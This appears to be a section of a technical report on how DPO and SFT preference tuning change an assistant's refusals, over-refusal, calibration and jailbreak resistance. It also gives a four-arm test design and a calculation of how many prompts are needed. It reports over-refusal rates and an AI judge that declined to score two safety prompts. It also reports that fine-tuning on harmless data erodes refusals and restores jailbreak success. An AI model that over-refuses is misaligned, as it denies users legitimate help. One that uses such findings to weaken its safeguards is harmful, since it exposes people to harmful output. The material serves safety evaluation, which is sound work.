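Over-refusal was only slightly higher in the Llama SFT model trained on natural refusals (9.6%) than in the one trained on stock refusals (9.2%). But the natural refusals averaged 71 words instead of 17, which conflicts with a preference for brevity. By the strictest measure, the model trained on them also gave usable harmful detail slightly more often (5.2% of replies compared with 4.0%).

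*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) started from three finished assistants, which is closer to a deployer's position. DPO on safety pairs cut the success rate of a jailbreak called AIM from 41.1% to 2.7%, but raised over-refusal from 20.5% to 27.7%. Later SFT on harmless instructions brought the jailbreak's success rate back up to 43.6%, slightly higher than on the original assistants. Without the earlier DPO, the same SFT raised it to 73.5%. Safety pairs therefore still help after an update, but deployers should include them again whenever they retrain.

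A deployer with access to the weights can also monitor the model separately from training. Guan and colleagues used a small classifier on the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter assistant to block harmful replies. After supervised fine-tuning on harmless data, the classifier cut the average jailbreak success rate from 50.0% to 4.2%, with a small rise in over-refusal.

### Beta, learning rate and number of steps

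Most published tests of beta measure quality. *Antislop* (2025), the closest to a brand-voice project, used DPO to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases. At a beta of 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but training suppressed only 74.7% of the unwanted phrases. Lower betas clearly reduced quality.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences between beta values on a paraphrase task, with the best result at 0.2. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained on pairs about declining to answer. Its model ranked 73.7% of the test pairs correctly with a beta of 0.1 and 70.1% with 0.01. At the lowest value, the model also lost some of its ability to follow instructions. But ranking two given answers doesn't test whether the model will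 decline when it writes its own answer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports broader sweeps of beta, learning rate and batch size, with scores that include two benchmarks on which an AI judge rates answer quality.

Beta seems to matter little for honesty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found an expected calibration error of 0.389 at a beta of 0.05, 0.377 at 0.10 and 0.370 at 0.20, compared with 0.097 for the pretrained Mistral-7B. Capping the margin worked better. After several passes through the data, the capped model gave 850 fewer wrong answers with at least 95% confidence than the model trained with ordinary DPO, a 35.3% reduction. The cap rarely takes effect in a normal short run, so a deployer may get much of the benefit by stopping early.

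The learning rate affects refusals more directly, since Lu and colleagues kept more of them by lowering it. *AsFT* (2025) compared two methods that mix safety examples into fine-tuning, and both kept harmful output low only within a narrow range of learning rates. In the legal project, a rate of 0.00005 caused sudden jumps in the gradient on refusal pairs, while at 0.000005 the model learned too slowly. Lowering the rate is therefore safe only if the deployer also checks that the model still learns what it should.

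A short training run doesn't guarantee safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of several models on only 100 harmless examples. The models had answered none of the harmful test requests before this SFT, but they answered more than half afterwards, even when the examples were the 100 that conflicted least with safety training. These were research models with freshly added safety training, so a commercial assistant may resist better. Testing safety during training and keeping the best checkpoint, as POROver does, is a better safeguard than fixing the number of steps.

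### An SFT term and low-rank adapters

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals they had seen with plain DPO by adding an SFT term and tuning its weight to preserve refusals. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and found 0.03 best, but compared them only on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests answer quality, so that weight may be too small to protect refusals.

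The effect of an SFT weight also depends on whether the software averages the SFT loss over tokens or sums it. With a weight of 0.5, the paper's SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which is 0.693. The unweighted SFT loss was therefore about 1.4 nats, presumably averaged per token. If a program sums over tokens instead, the warranty answer has an SFT loss of 16 nats, and a weight of 0.03 adds 0.48. Deployers who copy a published weight should check which method their software uses.

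Other penalties have had mixed results. On mathematics data, ORPO kept attack success low, but models trained with it learned less mathematics. KL-regularised tuning had the highest average attack success on the same data.

Low-rank adapters generally preserved safety in the UltraFeedback comparison by Taraghi and colleagues, but they don't guarantee it. When Zhang and colleagues used adapters to continue SFT on 7,473 school mathematics problems, the refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the Llama model with stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the one with natural refusals.

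### A perfect margin and no refusals

Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times without success before turning to SFT for safety. One attempt paired good refusals with harmful replies the model had given. After 153 steps at a beta of 0.1, the margin was 1.03, and the model's gain was larger for the chosen answer than for the rejected one in nearly every training pair. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests, and its replies to the training prompts hadn't changed.

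A margin of 1.03 means the gap between the two answers widened by 10.3 nats. The chosen refusals gained about 8.5 nats, which made them roughly 5,000 times as likely. A refusal that the model would have given once in a billion replies would now appear once in 200,000. The harmful reply lost less than 2 nats, so it remained more likely than the refusal.

Unlike a finished assistant, this model complied with nearly every harmful request before DPO, and 16 prompts can't rule out a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. But for any assistant, the preference losses that a host reports are not evidence of what it will write. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the loss improved while refusals became rarer, and with GPT-4o's answers the loss fell almost to zero but the models were still unsafe.

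Developers should also test the model after every stage of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined 12 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. DPO raised the share of unsafe answers in both main versions. Later reinforcement learning lowered that share on SORRY-Bench, but the ordinary assistant still finished at 3.9%, compared with 3.0% after SFT. A deployer who tested only the final model would not have known that an earlier checkpoint was safer.

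### A test with four arms

A shop can find out what its own pairs do by comparing four versions of its assistant:

- the untouched assistant
- SFT on the chosen answers
- DPO on the pairs
- DPO on the same pairs with an SFT term

The three trained versions start from the same assistant and use the same prompts, with a learning rate tuned for each method. Comparing SFT with the untouched assistant shows the effect of the chosen answers, and comparing DPO with SFT shows the combined effect of the rejected answers and the DPO loss. The last version shows whether keeping the probability of the chosen answers high prevents the damage.

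The shop saves checkpoints during each run and compares those that have made the same gain. Suppose it wants replies to be 20% shorter. SFT reaches that target at the end of training and has lost 2 points of refusals. DPO reaches it at an earlier checkpoint and has lost only 1 point, so it did less harm for the change the shop wanted. Comparing only the final checkpoints would make DPO look worse, because by then it has shortened replies by 45% and lost 8 points. If a version never reaches the target, the shop should report that instead of comparing it at a smaller gain.

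| Measure | Test prompts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Intended gain | New customer questions | Length, tone or whatever the pairs should change |
| Refusal | Blatant and borderline harmful requests | Share of requests the assistant declines |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that look harmful | Share of requests the assistant declines |
| Calibration | Questions with known answers | ECE and AUROC |
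| Hedging | The same questions | Share of wrong answers with a hedge, and share of right ones |
| Persona | Questions about identity, and customers with mistaken plans | How often the assistant says it is an AI, and how often it corrects the customer |

The shop should select checkpoints on one set of prompts and measure side effects on another, using the same chat format as on its website for both. Huang and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on 22,267 questions, and it gave 1,630 confidently wrong answers with its chat format and 864 without it.

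The confidence measure matters too, because agreement between repeated answers may not reveal doubt in a tuned model. Huang and colleagues report that a measure of this kind had an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models but 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. If the measure is already near chance on the assistant before the shop trains it, training can't make the measure much worse, and the shop needs another one.

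A person should read a sample of the replies. Menezes and colleagues checked the six of 218 replies that their automatic test had not counted as refusals. Four were refusals in unexpected wording, and only one was a real failure. On another test, their AI judge declined to score any model's reply to two of the six safety prompts, and the averages excluded those prompts without any warning.

### How many prompts detect a five-point fall

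Suppose the original assistant refuses 93% of harmful requests, and the shop wants to detect a fall to 88%. If it sent different prompts to the two models, it would need about 540 prompts for each, assuming the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Sending the same prompts to both models is more efficient, because only the prompts on which they behave differently carry information. Let $d$ be the fall to detect and $s$ the share of prompts on which one model refuses and the other doesn't. The number of prompts is approximately

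$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{s} + 0.84\sqrt{s - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}$$

If training removes refusals on 7% of prompts and adds them on 2%, then $d$ is 0.05, $s$ is 0.09, and the shop needs about 280 prompts. If it removes them on 10% and adds them on 5%, the net fall in refusals is the same, but the shop needs about 470 prompts. If it removes them on 5% and adds none, 155 prompts are enough.

Comparing all three trained versions with the untouched assistant creates three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by three to correct for this replaces 1.96 with 2.39 and raises the number of harmful requests needed from 280 to about 375. The four versions would then write 1,500 replies, which take little computing to generate but time to check.

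Menezes and colleagues enlarged their refusal test from 16 prompts to 218 for this reason. One changed reply among 16 moves the rate by more than six points. With 218 prompts and the same 7% and 2% changes, the test has about a 70% chance of detecting a five-point fall.

The calculation covers only the chance variation from which prompts are in the test, not differences between training runs. That is enough for deciding whether to release one particular model. If the shop wants to know whether DPO or SFT is safer for its data in general, it should repeat each run with several random seeds. Lu and colleagues used three. If a method's results vary by several points from run to run, adding test prompts won't reduce that variation.
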